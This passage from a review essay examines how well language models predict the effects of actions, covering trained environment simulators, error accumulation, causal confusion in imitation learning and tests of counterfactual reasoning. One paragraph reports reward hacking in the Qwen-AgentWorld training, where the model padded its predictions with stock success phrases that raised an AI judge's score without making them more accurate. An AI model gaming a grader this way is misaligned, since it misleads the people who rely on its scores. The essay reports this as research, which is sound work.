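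*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) bears more directly on counterfactual depth. The judge sees the model's description of the next web page and two real pages, one produced by the chosen action and the other by a different action at the same point. It doesn't see the current page or the action. The prediction succeeds only if it contains enough information to tell the two pages apart, so a prediction vague enough to fit any action would fail even if it were true.

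### Comparing actions from the same state

Models were worse at listing the available moves than at predicting the result of a given move. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact next state in 85% of cases but the exact list of legal moves in only 15%. Exact match is a strict measure, since one omission or one illegal move makes the list wrong, and the average overlap with the correct list was 0.78. Omissions still matter for planning, because a model that relies on its list would not consider the consequences of the missing moves.

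Average accuracy per action also doesn't show how often a model correctly predicts the result of every available action. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. If a model had a 0.85 probability of predicting each result correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only about 4% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions or around particular rules, so the true figure could be much higher.

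Researchers could measure this with ByteSized32-State-Prediction, because it includes all the valid actions at each point on the successful path. They could count a state as correct only when the model correctly predicts the results of several actions from it, and check whether it distinguishes correctly between those results. Wang and colleagues, Świechowski and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues instead report accuracy over individual transitions. Their results are good evidence that general-purpose models can predict the effects of many actions when asked, including actions that few people would choose. They are weaker evidence that a model can correctly distinguish the effects of a whole set of alternative actions.

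## Models trained to predict what an environment does next

A prompt can describe a state and an action, but it rarely contains every rule of the environment, such as how many degrees a particular stove heats a pan. Researchers can supply this information by training a model on records of what happened when an agent acted. Because training changes the model's weights, its accuracy afterward is evidence of what a language model can learn, but only indirect evidence of what it could predict before training.

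### Learning from recorded interactions

A record of this kind, called a trajectory, alternates between actions and observations. In the room with the box and the key, the agent opens the box, the environment shows a key inside, the agent takes the key, and so on. The model is trained as in ordinary next-token prediction, except that only the observations are targets. It predicts each observation from the history and the latest action.

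As with ordinary stories, training on records of sensible behaviour may do little to teach the model to use the action. If the agents nearly always take the key once the box is open, the model can predict the next observation from the history alone.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (results of calls to software tools). GPT-4o produced 40,000 trajectories for each of the first three and 70,000 for WebShop, including failed attempts. StableToolBench already had a public set of 160,000 single calls.

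The table compares the trained Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which only received instructions or three worked examples. It gives the percentage of next observations that each model predicted word for word, along with whether the task was complete.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
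| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Some of this gap comes from wording rather than knowledge of what actions do. A trained model has learned the exact phrases each environment uses, while Claude had to guess or infer them from three examples. In the most extreme case, StableToolBench, none of the seven prompted models matched a single reply exactly. On word overlap, a more lenient measure, the trained Qwen model still scored 79% and the prompted models at most 14%, but this measure also rewards familiar phrasing.

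In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues also gave the trained models a full description of the starting state, which can include objects hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a small model can learn the rules of these games, but they don't show that it can infer which objects are hidden.

In the three text games, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 trajectories, and a model with only 1.5 billion weights predicted most transitions. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories, and on StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often inside the trained model as in the real game even when the rooms had new layouts or were of new types, so the model had learned more than a list of particular rooms.

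### How errors accumulate

For a rollout, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gets step i right, given that it got all the earlier steps right. The probability that a rollout of k steps contains no error is then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

If every step has the same accuracy p, this is simply p to the power k. Small differences in one-step accuracy then become very large ones:

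| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | Longest rollout with at least an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1 step |
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |

The calculation treats errors as independent, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of its rollouts and has an 80% chance of getting each step right in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, but it completes 55% of ten-step rollouts without an error, rather than the 35% the calculation predicts, because its errors all fall in the difficult half.

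Single-step accuracy can also overstate how well a model predicts many steps ahead. Single-step tests usually start from true histories that resemble the training data, whereas a long rollout may lead to unfamiliar situations in which the model is less accurate. Once the model has made an error, its later inputs are wrong as well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a model can fail over many steps in this way even when its single-step predictions are accurate.

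Whether an error persists depends on the environment. If a model wrongly records a lamp as on and somebody then switches it off, the next predicted state may be right again. The probability of a correct final state can therefore be higher than the probability that every step was correct. In a sequence of cup swaps, the error persists because applying a correct swap to a wrong order always gives another wrong order.

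Errors may also be concentrated in the parts of the state that an observer cannot see. *ScratchWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can work out the consequences of running a program, measured accuracy after two steps and after 20. Between the two, average accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points over the whole state and by 14.2 on the hidden parts. Models still got 88–95% of the state right on average after 20 steps. Overall, however, they got the entire state exactly right in only 38–62% of cases.

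Errors can also spread within a single prediction. Deshpande (2026) points out in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* that an ordinary language model writes a state from left to right, so a wrong entry near the beginning can cause errors in the rest. Deshpande instead tested models that fill in masked words in any order. These often scored higher than larger ordinary models, but the scores mostly measured similarity to the true text, which is weak evidence about whether the predicted effects were right.

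### Acting inside a predicted world

Li and colleagues tested long rollouts by letting agents act inside the trained model, which supplied every observation in place of the environment. They then replayed each agent's actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly. These are four of the results for the trained Qwen model:

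| Agent and environment | Success in the real environment | Success according to the model | Success of replayed actions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 58.0% | 55.9% | 57.4% | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciWorld | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TextWorld | 97.4% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, WebShop | 29.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 0.56 |

Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop, so plans made in the predicted games usually worked about as well as plans made in the real ones. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the predictions were right. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld game in the model's predictions, yet about three in ten of those action sequences failed in the real game. The opposite happened in SciWorld, where some of Claude's actions worked although the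 model had predicted they would fail.

WebShop is harder because the model can't know which of many products a search will return. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could apparently predict what clicking on a product would do once it had the right list of products.

### Dependence on varied behaviour

The trained models worked less well for weak agents, which more often took actions that GPT-4o, the source of the training data, would have avoided. These actions resemble the detours in the Manhattan experiments. To test whether more varied data would help, Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second.

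The evidence for a general benefit is weaker than this example suggests. For the four agents whose trajectories were not in the mixed training set, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but the average success rate of their replayed actions rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. Much of the improvement in the ratio came from GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded only 12.6% of the time in the real environment, so a few extra successes raised its ratio a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the mixed data, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though that data included Claude's own trajectories.

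### Predicting several steps together

A model can read a whole sequence of actions at once instead of feeding each prediction back into the next call. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a summary of the current state and then list the changes that each planned action would cause. A separate program applies these changes to the summary and leaves the other facts as they were, so the model can't miscopy them.

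Training rewarded the model for accurate observations at the end of the sequence and at the steps in between. At ten steps, it outscored the best model that predicted directly from the history by a relative 12.3% in SciWorld and 9.3% in CEO-Bench, another interactive text environment. When the researchers inserted a false fact into the starting summary, step-by-step rollouts kept carrying it forward, while its effect faded in the new model. Errors can still spread because the model writes its list of changes in order and can read earlier entries as it writes later ones.

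Wang, Gao and colleagues also compared predictions for different future actions from the same point, which comes much closer to testing counterfactual depth than measuring average accuracy does. If a model uses the actions, its predictions should differ more where the real outcomes differ more. Only the new model's predictions did so to a statistically significant degree. For the other models, differences between predictions were either unrelated to the real differences or tended to be smaller where the real differences were larger. A model can therefore learn from action-labelled records and still fail to distinguish properly between possible actions.

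### Changes and non-changes again

Supervised training raises the probability of each token in the recorded observation, so it may penalize a small error in an important value no more than an unusual choice of word. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions directly. The model writes several predictions for the same state and action, a program compares each with the true result, and training makes the better ones more probable.

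The researchers started with a small model with 1.5 billion weights and trained it on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They then applied reinforcement learning, using the text-game transitions from earlier tests of GPT-4. In the table, the simple reward is for a completely correct answer, and the tailored reward reflects the task's structure.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
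|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After supervised training | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, simple reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Overall, the small model almost matched GPT-4, but it remained 18 percentage points behind on the cases where something changes. The averages imply that about 59% of the test cases involve no change. A program that always returned the old state would get those cases right, provided that the actions also left the game's score unchanged. Its accuracy would then be higher than the overall result with the simple reward.

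Nearly nine-tenths of the overall gain from reinforcement learning with the tailored reward came from cases where the action left the state unchanged. The model mostly got better at recognising actions that have no effect and copying the state correctly. Its accuracy on cases where the state changed also rose by almost ten points, so it hadn't merely learned to answer "no change" more often.

The second experiment in *RLVR-World* avoids much of this problem by scoring only the changes. The model reads a text version of a web page and predicts which items a click or other action will add, remove or alter. Reinforcement learning raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented changes, from 49.9% to 65.1%.

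### Qwen-AgentWorld and its seven environments

The largest of these projects covers the environments in which commercial agents work. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained models with 35 billion and 397 billion weights to predict the responses of software tools, web search, terminals (where users type commands), programming environments, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, the model reads and writes a text description of the screen instead of an image. The team collected more than ten million trajectories and used them in three stages:

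1. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict recorded responses token by token, without written reasoning. The team added texts on subjects such as law and medicine, since simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before predicting. Another model had written three versions of each example, and a judge had selected the best.
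3. In reinforcement learning, it practised on 92,308 examples. Nine-tenths of the reward came from a language model acting as a judge and one-tenth from automatic checks.

Some design choices made it less useful for the model to repeat its input. In the first stage, the team ignored most of the tokens in responses that mainly echoed the command. For the graphical environments, it removed steps in which the screen had not changed, usually because the system was slow. Keeping these steps would have taught the model to copy the old screen whatever the action, but removing them left fewer examples of actions that really do nothing.

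During reinforcement learning, the model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded by adding the automatic checks and giving the judge stricter instructions.

To test the models, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 prediction tasks taken from real runs by five strong agents. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The team averages these ratings and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives results for the four text-based environments and the average for all seven.

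| Environment | Qwen3.5-397B, without the special training | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 68.31 | 68.24 | 70.10 |
| Web search | 30.81 | 37.82 | 37.26 |
| Terminal | 55.30 | 57.73 | 53.69 |
| Programming | 64.44 | 68.49 | 66.29 |
| Average of all seven | 54.74 | 58.71 | 58.25 |

The large Qwen model had the highest average of the models tested, less than half a point above GPT-5.4. The special training helped the smaller model more, raising its average from 47.73 to 56.39. In a separate set of automatic checks, GPT-5.4 scored 72.93 and the large Qwen model 67.12. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher than the large Qwen model on these checks, although the paper ranks it second.

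Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's average rating for factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of five, while its rating for consistency rose from 2.81 to 3.10. Every model scored lowest on web search, as expected when correct answers depend on the contents of particular web pages.

### Training on terminals alone

In another experiment, the Qwen Team skipped the first two stages of this training and gave a 35-billion-weight model reinforcement learning on terminal tasks only. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in environments it hadn't practiced in, from 52.0 to 63.5 in programming, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 with software tools.

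The team concludes that the model learned general principles of how environments respond to actions. This may explain part of the improvement, especially in programming, which involves many of the same files and commands as terminal work. But predicting terminal output can't teach a model which pages a search engine will return, and the improvements began within the first ten training steps. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning how to present an answer, what to leave out and how to use knowledge it already had.

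### What the rubric measures

A score of 58.71 is based on average ratings across five dimensions, so it isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. A terminal prediction with a perfect layout but the wrong result might receive 5 for format, 1 for factual accuracy and 4 for each of the other three dimensions. One with a clumsier layout but the right result might receive 2 for format, 5 for factual accuracy, and 4, 4 and 3 for the others. Both average 3.6, but an agent could learn what its command does only from the second.

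The judge also applies different standards to different kinds of content. If an agent writes a file and later displays it, the prediction must match the file exactly. The judge accepts any plausible content in the right format when the agent displays a file that the history never described, and it also accepts plausible times and process numbers. This is fairer than exact matching, which failed models for not guessing an identifier, but it lets a prediction score well even when it is wrong about what the agent was trying to find out.

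A prediction may resemble the real outcome overall but omit what matters for a decision. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes research in which a predicted WebShop page was close to the real one in wording and meaning but lacked the product the agent needed. A much less similar prediction that included the product would have led the agent to the right action.

Despite these limits, the scores are useful for comparing models. Three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, although some were much stricter than others. But AgentWorldBench tests predictions only for the action that a strong agent took at each point, given the real history. It doesn't test whether a model would correctly predict a different result for another action, or how quickly its errors would spread in a rollout.

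### Predictions in the agent's own reasoning

The Qwen Team also took a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict environments and used it as an agent, without further training. It did better on seven agent benchmarks than it had before the reinforcement learning. The team then found where the model's written reasoning on terminal tasks predicted what the environment would do next, and compared those predictions with the actual responses. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the reinforcement learning to 78.3% after it.

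This evidence is valuable because the agent made the predictions unprompted while working on a task. But the figures cover only steps where a prediction appears in the text, and the two versions of the model took different actions and made different predictions. The later version may have predicted better, or it may have made more easy predictions.

The comparison also covers only actions the agent carries out, since other actions produce no response to check. It therefore leaves out predictions about rejected actions, which are the most relevant to counterfactual depth. One example in the paper does include such a prediction. A mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list, and the trained agent reasoned that changing only the delivery route would not help, because the server checks its list of recipients first. The agent changed that list instead and completed the task. The earlier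 version of the agent predicted that changing the route would help, and it ran out of time. A single selected example cannot show how often this happens, and testing whether predictions generally guide an agent's choices requires other experiments.

### Predicting a program line by line

Programs provide cleaner training data because a computer can run them and record every intermediate state in a trace. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights that Meta trained partly on such traces. In a Python trace, the action is the next line to run and the state is the values of the variables. The model predicts both, line by line.

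Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, investigated where such predictions fail. The model correctly predicted the output of 85.0% of the short programs in one benchmark and 91.4% in another. In the first, 73% of its wrong answers involved text strings, although only 46% of the correct outputs were strings. Some other failures occurred because the record of every step exceeded the available space.

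To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani chained simple functions, applying each to the result of the one before. On non-string data such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 test cases right with five functions. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five. The model averaged 95.3% accuracy on single string functions, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-function cases right.

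Rahmani attributes this to the model reading tokens rather than characters. The separator "-." is a single token by itself, but inside the string "a-.-.b" the same characters are divided differently and that token never appears. A function that changes a string can therefore alter its tokens in ways that make the next function harder to apply, so in this case accuracy on separate steps is a poor guide to accuracy over a rollout.

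In another test, the model had to follow up to 128 rearrangements of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it miscopied the next command, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps. If errors were independent, that would be about one mistake in every 1,200 updates. The model had therefore learned the transition function for these commands very well.

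This success is compatible with the mathematical limits on transformers, because the model writes out the whole state after each command. It also shows why a failed rollout doesn't necessarily mean that a model is ignorant of what actions do.

### What training adds

These experiments show that transformers can learn to predict the effects of actions, almost perfectly in some environments. But the model may have learned the rules of a game from the 40,000 fine-tuning trajectories rather than from its earlier training, so the results don't establish that training on ordinary text produces the same ability. Very powerful probes have a similar problem, because a probe may learn the task itself.

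Poor performance before fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacked the knowledge. Wu and colleagues' small model initially predicted only 0.1% of changed states correctly, but it also scored just 12% on unchanged ones, where copying the state would have been enough. It evidently had trouble producing a usable answer at all.

Models that did well without the special training provide better evidence about ordinary training. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples raised its accuracy in SciWorld by 16 percentage points without changing its weights, and GPT-5.4 came within half a point of the best specially trained model on AgentWorldBench. Such models must already have learned a good deal about how environments respond. It is less clear what they learned this from, because companies rarely publish their full training data, which may include records of agents at work. Even public text contains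 some interaction records. For example, the Qwen Team collected recordings of terminal sessions from public sources.

One way to separate the effects of training on text from those of training on trajectories would be to train two copies of the same network on the same trajectories, one starting from random weights and the other already trained on text. If the second copy did better, that would show that the text training had helped, although some of the improvement would come simply from having already learned the language.

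More trajectories of the usual kind may not be enough to teach a model to compare actions. A trajectory normally records the result of only one action at each point, usually chosen by an agent trying to succeed. Training on records in which agents try several actions from the same state would directly penalise a model for predicting the same result for all of them.

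## Effects of an action versus what the action signals

A person may act on information that the record of the action leaves out. For example, people who take fever medicine usually have a fever, so a model trained on text can learn that talk of fever follows "he took the medicine" without learning what the medicine does. Its predictions about other people's behaviour would often be right, but they could be badly wrong if somebody used them to decide whether to take the medicine.

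### Seeing an open umbrella and opening one

Suppose that it rains with probability 0.3, and that people open their umbrellas with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.1 otherwise. Someone who can't tell whether it is raining sees a passer-by with an open umbrella. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain is now

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{open}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

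If the same observer opens their own umbrella without checking the weather, the probability of rain stays at 0.3, because the observer's choice, unlike the passer-by's, did not depend on the weather. Researchers who study causation write do(open) for an action taken regardless of its usual causes, so P(rain | do(open)) = 0.3.

The same difference affects predictions of what happens next. Let s be the state, a the action and o the outcome. Then

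$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

Both sums contain the same transition probabilities, P(o | s, a), and differ only in how much weight they give to each possible state. If the prompt states the whole situation, only one state is possible and both sums reduce to P(o | s, a). For example, if the prompt states that it is raining, the street will get wet no matter who opens an umbrella or why. A model that learned only by observing other people can therefore still predict an action's effect correctly when the prompt fully describes the situation.

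Observing an action and performing it lead to different predictions when the description leaves something out. If the prompt mentions only dark clouds, which raise the probability of rain to 0.6, seeing an open umbrella raises it to 0.93, while opening one leaves it at 0.6. Tests that supply the complete state of a game avoid this problem. In web and terminal tasks, much of the state is hidden, so an expert's command can be evidence of what is on the server as well as a cause of what happens next.

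### Models that treat their own choices as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model trained to imitate experts can make mistakes when it starts to act for itself. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but it can't see where the prize is before each choice.

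The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about where the prize is.

Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The table shows the probability the model should then assign to machine 3 being the best, and the probability it assigns if it mistakes its own choice for the expert's.

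| | Before the choice | After choosing machine 3 | After winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice treated as evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Own choice treated as an intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The deluded model, which treats its own choices as evidence, becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. Ortega and colleagues ran this version and one that treats its choices as interventions three times each, for 20 rounds per run. The deluded version settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, and in one of these it chose the same wrong machine 19 times. The other version ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

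Language models are vulnerable to this problem because their own words and other people's appear in a single stream of text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a second time. In training text, people who stated what was on the menu usually knew, so the model's own guess looks like a statement from someone who knew. Chat software now marks which words came from the model, so a model can in principle learn to treat them differently. But if well-informed people wrote the training examples that carry that mark, the marked words would still look like evidence.

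Animals have a related mechanism. When the brain issues a motor command, it sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the sensory systems, which can then discount the sensations that the movement causes. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the efference copy as a way of separating self-caused events from external ones.

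### Teaching a model not to learn from its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose changing how the model learns to act. The model predicts what the expert would do, picks an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals the action they would have taken, and the training procedure penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the correction concerns an action that the model may not have taken. For observations, the model learns to predict what the environment does, which they call factual teaching. The history now contains the model's own actions, which depend on the hidden fact only through what the model could already infer, so the model learns that these actions give no further information about that fact.

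This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because a recording becomes useless once the model picks a different action from the expert's. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, since the prize may have been in the other box when it was made. More data would not solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

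An action gives extra information about the state of the world only if the demonstrator knew something that the record leaves out. GPT-4o produced the text-game trajectories in *From Word to World*, choosing its actions from the observations it received. If a trajectory includes all of those observations, GPT-4o's choice to open a drawer gives no extra information about what is inside. Recordings of people at terminals are riskier, because a person may type a command after a colleague has told them what is wrong, and the recording may not include that conversation.

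### Learning from other people's experiments

A learner that never acts can still learn from the results of others' experiments, not only from undisturbed observations. For example, a person who reads a scientific paper can learn about causes from its experiments without performing them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a neural network can do something similar.

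In Lampinen and colleagues' first environment, five variables, A to E, influence one another in ways that change every episode. An agent has five steps to set variables and observe the effects on the others, and then has to make one particular variable as large as possible. They trained the agent only to imitate an expert who ran these experiments and used the results, so it took no actions of its own during training. D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the agent still earned close to the maximum reward.

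An agent could also earn some reward by repeating whichever experiment had produced the largest value. Suppose that each variable can be set anywhere from −3 to 3, and that setting A to 3 raised E by 3, while setting D to −1 lowered E by 2. This strategy would set A to 3 again, but the untested option of setting D to 3 would raise E by 6 if the effect is proportional. Lampinen and colleagues compared their agent with this strategy, a more sophisticated version of it and two strategies based on correlations. Their agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than any of these did.

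The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In a text game, the model had to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward by changing objects and observing the results. The prompt contained four worked episodes, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could work out that the third property mattered in a new episode, but only if the worked episodes included explanations or written reasoning. The test used only three prompts per condition, and the researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties.

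These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues because the experts learned the answer in different ways. The expert with the boxes was told it privately, whereas the expert with the five variables worked it out from experiments that appear in the record. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to be more robust, and they don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Their environments were small, and the agent had to be able to experiment during the test.

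Nearly perfect predictions in ALFWorld have since confirmed that a model can learn the effects of actions that other agents took. However, most of the models that Wang, Gao and colleagues compared did not properly distinguish the outcomes of different future actions.

### Three questions called counterfactual

Researchers use "counterfactual" for an action that nobody has taken yet, for a world with different rules, and for a past that went differently. The umbrella example gives a different calculation for each:

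| Question | What changes | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| What if I opened my umbrella now? | the next action | 0.30 |
| What would an open umbrella mean if people used them mainly against the sun (0.1 in rain, 0.9 otherwise)? | a rule of the world | 0.05 |
| I saw a passer-by with an open umbrella. Would it be raining if they had kept it closed? | a past action | 0.79 |

The answer to the last question is 0.79 because the passer-by did open the umbrella, and that remains evidence about the weather even if we imagine the umbrella closed. Actually seeing a closed umbrella would lower the probability of rain to about 0.05.

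Counterfactual depth mainly concerns actions not taken, although Corcoran and colleagues also include alternative pasts. The last stage of Lampinen and colleagues' experiment tests predictions about such actions, because the agent has to compare settings it may never have tried. Success on tasks with altered rules is less direct evidence, suggesting that a model can apply a transition function it has just read rather than one it has learned from many examples.

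### Chess with the pieces rearranged

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did fairly well and altered an assumption behind each, to separate general skill from familiarity. In their chess task, a model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. The altered version swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops, so opening with a knight to g3 became legal and opening with a knight to f3 became illegal.

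Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions, such as where the knights now start, to check that the model had understood the change. The table gives GPT-4's results when it was asked to reason step by step.

| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chess openings | knights and bishops exchanged | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
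| Give a program's output | lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Find a matching card in the game SET | one matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Add two-digit numbers | base 9, not base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |

GPT-4 could give the positions of the pieces but was barely better than chance at judging which openings were legal. The chess task is a weaker test of altered rules than it seems, because it changes the starting position but not how the pieces move. The program task is closer to changing the transition function, since what many instructions do depends on how lists are numbered.

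Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relied partly on procedures tied to the usual version of each task. It could still adapt to some extent. Its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% with 16 worked examples in the prompt, and it generally did better on variants that are common in ordinary text. The researchers hypothesize that people would cope with the changes if given enough time.

Results for models newer than GPT-4 are mixed. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on choosing the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions were common in master games, a third came from random opening moves, and the rest had pieces scattered over random squares. All the models proposed illegal moves much more often in unfamiliar positions, even though the rules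 were the same throughout and the prompt described the whole position. Most of these tests allowed the models little reasoning. GPT-5 did better with a moderate amount, but the benefit per token of reasoning was relatively smaller in unfamiliar positions.

Świechowski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted checkers states exactly right 85% of the time when the prompt stated formal rules and disguised familiar names. It scored 70% in a variant called "mustjump" and 95% in one called "newgoals". All the scores are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 cases per game, so the gap between 85% and 70% may be only three cases. These results suggest that a strong model can use a stated variant of a known game. However, new goals change who wins and don't necessarily change what a move does to the board.

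Changing how the pieces move would be a stricter test. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives chess pieces invented moves, such as exactly two squares diagonally. But the models have to infer the rules from examples, which is a different skill from predicting the result of a move under a stated rule.

### A different past

A reasoner has to use what actually happened to work out what would have happened had the action been different. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) follows a standard three-step account of this. The reasoner infers the hidden circumstances from the actual outcome, supposes a different action, and predicts the new outcome under the same circumstances.

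Their main test uses the equation y = βx + u, where u stands for everything about a case other than x that affects the outcome. Suppose each unit of water makes a plant grow 2 cm, and a plant that received 3 units grew 7 cm. Water accounts for 6 cm, so the remaining 1 cm came from something else, such as a sunny spot. With 5 units, the same plant would have grown 11 cm. For a new plant in an average spot, where u is zero, the prediction would be only 10 cm. In general, if x′ is the changed value, the answer is

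$$y' = y + \beta\,(x' - x)$$

Miller and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on many sequences with different values of β. Each sequence listed pairs of x and y, and the model had to predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different. To do this, it had to estimate β from the pairs and keep the other circumstances of the chosen pair the same. With enough pairs, its error was close to the minimum possible. A version without attention heads did no better than always predicting the average answer.

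This shows that a transformer can learn the calculation when trained on such questions, but not that a model trained on ordinary text would have learned it. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) judged general models to be weak at counterfactual questions. They proposed further training, along with scores that balance accuracy on what happened and on what would have happened. Scoring the two together matters because a model that simply repeated its answer about what happened would also be right about what would have happened whenever the outcome stayed the same.

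### Whether a system has to act to understand

Some theorists doubt that any amount of reading can replace acting. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues argue that living things learn their generative models by pursuing goals in the world. An animal has to predict and control how its movements change what it senses, and every movement tests its model. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this essential to genuine understanding and contrast it with the passive training of generative AI.

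Part of this argument is that acting can provide information that watching doesn't. Someone who opens umbrellas at random soon discovers that they don't bring rain, whereas someone who only watches other people might not. Lampinen and colleagues' results weaken this part, because text also reports what happened when people intervened. But an animal can choose to try the action whose result it is least sure of, while a model trained on existing text depends on somebody having tried that action and written about it.

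The other part concerns what outcomes mean to the learner. An animal has to keep itself alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it from the start. Neither better predictions on a test nor more recorded experiments would answer this point.

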